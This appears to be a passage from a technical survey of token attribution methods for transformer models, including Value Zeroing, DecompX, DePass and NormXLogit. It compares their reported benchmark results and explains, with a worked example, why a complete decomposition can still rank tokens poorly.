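A layer's output can also be recomputed without one token's content. This is the idea of Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, propose. For each layer and each position $j$, the method sets the value vector at $j$ to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer, and compares the new output at position $i$ with the original:

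$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j})$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the original output and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector at $j$. For example, if the output changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The queries and keys stay the same, so the layer's attention weights don't change. Because the comparison comes at the end of the layer, it includes the feed-forward block without approximation. Covering every layer takes about as much computation as one forward pass per token, which is similar to leave-one-out.

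Mohebbi and colleagues tested BERT on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another, as in "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne". They blanked out one token at a time, measured how much the probability of the correct form fell, and correlated these drops with each method's scores. All the attention-based methods used rollout. For a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, the correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.21 for the gradient-based method DeepLift, 0.19 for ALTI, −0.07 for attention weights and −0.09 for GlobEnc.

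Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but at 0.31 it was weak. The test also contradicts GlobEnc's results on the residual connection. Adding it to vector lengths had raised the correlation with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73 on SST-2, but here it lowered the correlation with removal from 0.14 to −0.05. The two tests used different tasks and different reference measures, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that length-based measures give the residual connection too much weight, and treat what it carries as the position's own content even though earlier layers have mixed in other tokens.

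In one test sentence, the model had to choose between "were" and "is". The subject was "pictures", but a second noun, "hat", could mislead the model. Blanking out "pictures" lowered the probability of "were", the correct verb, by 0.99. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" highly, while gradient-based methods tended to highlight "hat" and attention-based methods tended to highlight the classification token.

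The result may not carry over to other tasks. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) found that Value Zeroing combined by rollout did poorly on SST-2 and MNLI with RoBERTa, although they say a mismatch in settings may have contributed. They blame the original test for removing only one token at a time, which misses redundancy between tokens. This objection is weak for the grammar sentences, where a single word usually decides the answer, but it could explain why success on those sentences did not predict success on reviews.

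### Carrying the contributions to the classifier

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing reduce every contribution to a single number before they combine the layers. DecompX keeps whole vectors. It divides the vector at each position into one part per input token, and takes all the parts through the model:

1. At the input, the vector at each position belongs entirely to the token there.
2. In the attention block, each part moves with the attention weight that the head gave to the whole vector. If the vector at "cabinets" contains a part from "key", a position that attends to "cabinets" receives that part separately, and the credit still goes to "key".
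3. The residual connection adds the parts the position already held, and normalization works as in GlobEnc.
4. In the feed-forward block, each token gets a share of a unit's output in proportion to what it added to the unit's input.
5. The model's learned constants, or biases, belong to no token. DecompX divides them according to how strongly each part aligns with them.
6. The classifier turns the parts at the classification token into a positive or negative share of each class's logit.

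For the part that token $k$ contributes at position $i$, steps 2 and 3 before normalization are

$$x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\text{mid}} = x_{i \leftarrow k} + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^{h}\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h$$

The final shares add up to the class's logit, as in relevance propagation.

Modarressi and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with mask tokens and averaged the fall in probability over different percentages of tokens masked. They used BERT on the three kinds of task from the GlobEnc study plus QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Each of the last three rows shows DecompX with a different part left out.

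| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
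| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX performed best on every dataset, mostly by a wide margin. The study did not include attention weights or rollout, but rollout had done much worse than GlobEnc in the ALTI experiments.

Including the classifier made the biggest difference on all four datasets. Without it, DecompX ranks tokens by vector length, which has no sign, and did worse than GlobEnc on SST-2. This fits the idea that unsigned scores fail on reviews because reviews mix praise with complaints. Following the feed-forward blocks helped on three datasets but made no difference on QNLI. Including the biases slightly worsened three of the four scores.

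The lead over gradients is probably exaggerated. Modarressi and colleagues removed the signs from the gradient scores before comparing them with a signed method. They also used only about ten points for integrated gradients, fewer than the method usually needs. A comparison with signed gradients would show how much of the lead comes from the detailed accounting and how much from the sign.

### Do the gains hold for large decoders?

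Most tests of these four methods used encoders of about BERT's size, and none of the original studies compared the methods with layer-averaged attention. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test DecompX even on GPT-2.

Hong and colleagues' method, DePass, applies much the same approach to decoders. It also gives each input token a separate part of every vector, holds the attention weights fixed, and ends with signed shares of the next token's logit. It differs mainly in how it divides the output of the feed-forward blocks. Besides the tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Hong and colleagues report favourable results for five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

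Other researchers' results are less favourable. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues measured total scores of 72.4 for averaged attention, 59.2 for DePass and 12.4 for Information Flow Routes, a related way of tracing contributions between positions. DePass was also slow on these longer texts, taking 5,452 seconds while LTP took 129. On the short statements of Known 1000, DePass took 15 seconds and LTP took 5. DePass slows down on longer texts because it stores a part for every pair of positions, so a 300-token prompt has 300 vectors per layer but 90,000 parts.

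DePass clearly adds the ability to explain things other than the final output. Hong and colleagues gave models a question together with a false statement and trained simple classifiers to recognize untruthful content in the models' internal vectors. The existing method TACS masks the tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to trace the untruthful signal back to the input tokens it came from, and masked the same number of those. On questions about facts, the false statement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.6% to 3.3%. Masking with TACS brought it back to 16.0%, and masking with DePass to 59.2%. DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The experiment had no attention baseline, but averaged attention cannot take an internal signal as its target.

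A much simpler method also does well. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, apply the model's output layer to the final vector at every position, instead of only the one that makes the prediction. They multiply the resulting logit for the chosen class $c$ by the length of the token's input vector:

$$s_i = \lVert x_i^{0} \rVert_2 \cdot \text{logit}_c(x_i^{L})$$

The method uses the length of a word's input vector as a sign of how informative the word is, since rarer words tend to have longer vectors. It needs one forward pass and doesn't trace anything through the layers. It took 0.36 seconds per 512-token text, compared with 2.36 seconds for DecompX.

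On SST-2 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, NormXLogit had a comprehensiveness of 0.341. The three gradient methods scored 0.216 to 0.236, below the random ranking's 0.256. NormXLogit also scored higher than the gradient methods on MNLI (0.519 against at most 0.448) and QNLI (0.363 against at most 0.353). On BERT, DecompX scored higher than NormXLogit on all three tasks (for example, 0.574 against 0.423 on SST-2), but Abbasi and colleagues could not run DecompX on Llama 2. NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods on sufficiency, and the study had no attention baseline.

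These gradient scores were also unsigned, so NormXLogit's success is further evidence that using signed scores for a specific target helps a lot, even without tracing the model's computation in detail. NormXLogit has a weakness in causal decoders, where the vector at each position contains information from all earlier positions. In "a great movie", for example, "movie" may score highly because of "great". At the last position, the logit is the model's own prediction, whatever the last token is.

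### Why a complete account can still give a poor ranking

In DecompX and DePass, the tokens' shares add up to the model's output. This rules out some mistakes but doesn't determine what each token's share should be. Suppose three tokens add 3, −1 and 0 to the input of one unit in a feed-forward block. The total is 2, and the unit passes positive numbers on unchanged, so its output is also 2. The table compares three ways of dividing this output with the effect of removing each token.

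| Rule | Token adding 3 | Token adding −1 | Token adding 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the input, as in DecompX | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Subtract the minimum, then divide in proportion | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, as in DePass | 1.87 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Change in output if removed | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Under all three rules the shares add up to exactly 2, but two of the rules assign part of that total to a token that added nothing. The proportional rule comes closest here to the effect of removing each token. But if the second token added −4 instead of −1, the unit's output and every share would be 0, even though removing that token would raise the output to 3.

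Hong and colleagues compared these kinds of rule on Known 1000 with the smaller Llama 2. Removing the top 10% of tokens changed the answer's probability by 80.8% with softmax, 64.8% with the rule that subtracts the minimum, and 59.4% with linear division. Softmax also did better when only the top tokens remained. They describe softmax as a heuristic, and its success in this test can't be predicted from the example. Much of a method's performance can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice that leaves the totals unchanged.

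Methods that combine layers by rollout also wrongly assume that each layer uses all parts of a vector equally. Suppose 80% of the vector at position b came from token a and 20% from b itself, but the next layer uses only the part from b. Rollout still gives token a 80% of the credit, whereas DecompX can give it none. Better layer scores don't solve this problem or remove the bias towards early tokens in causal decoders, although a realistic measure of the residual connection slows the growth of that bias.

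Keeping whole vectors avoids these assumptions, but DecompX and DePass still hold the attention weights fixed. Like CP-LRP, they therefore give a word such as "shortest" in a question no credit for directing the model's attention to one number in a report instead of another. LTP splits credit evenly between content and the parts that control its movement. Jantsch and colleagues tried other splits and found that token rankings on Known 1000 were best with 50% to 70% on content, so a method that follows only content leaves out something that affects the ranking.
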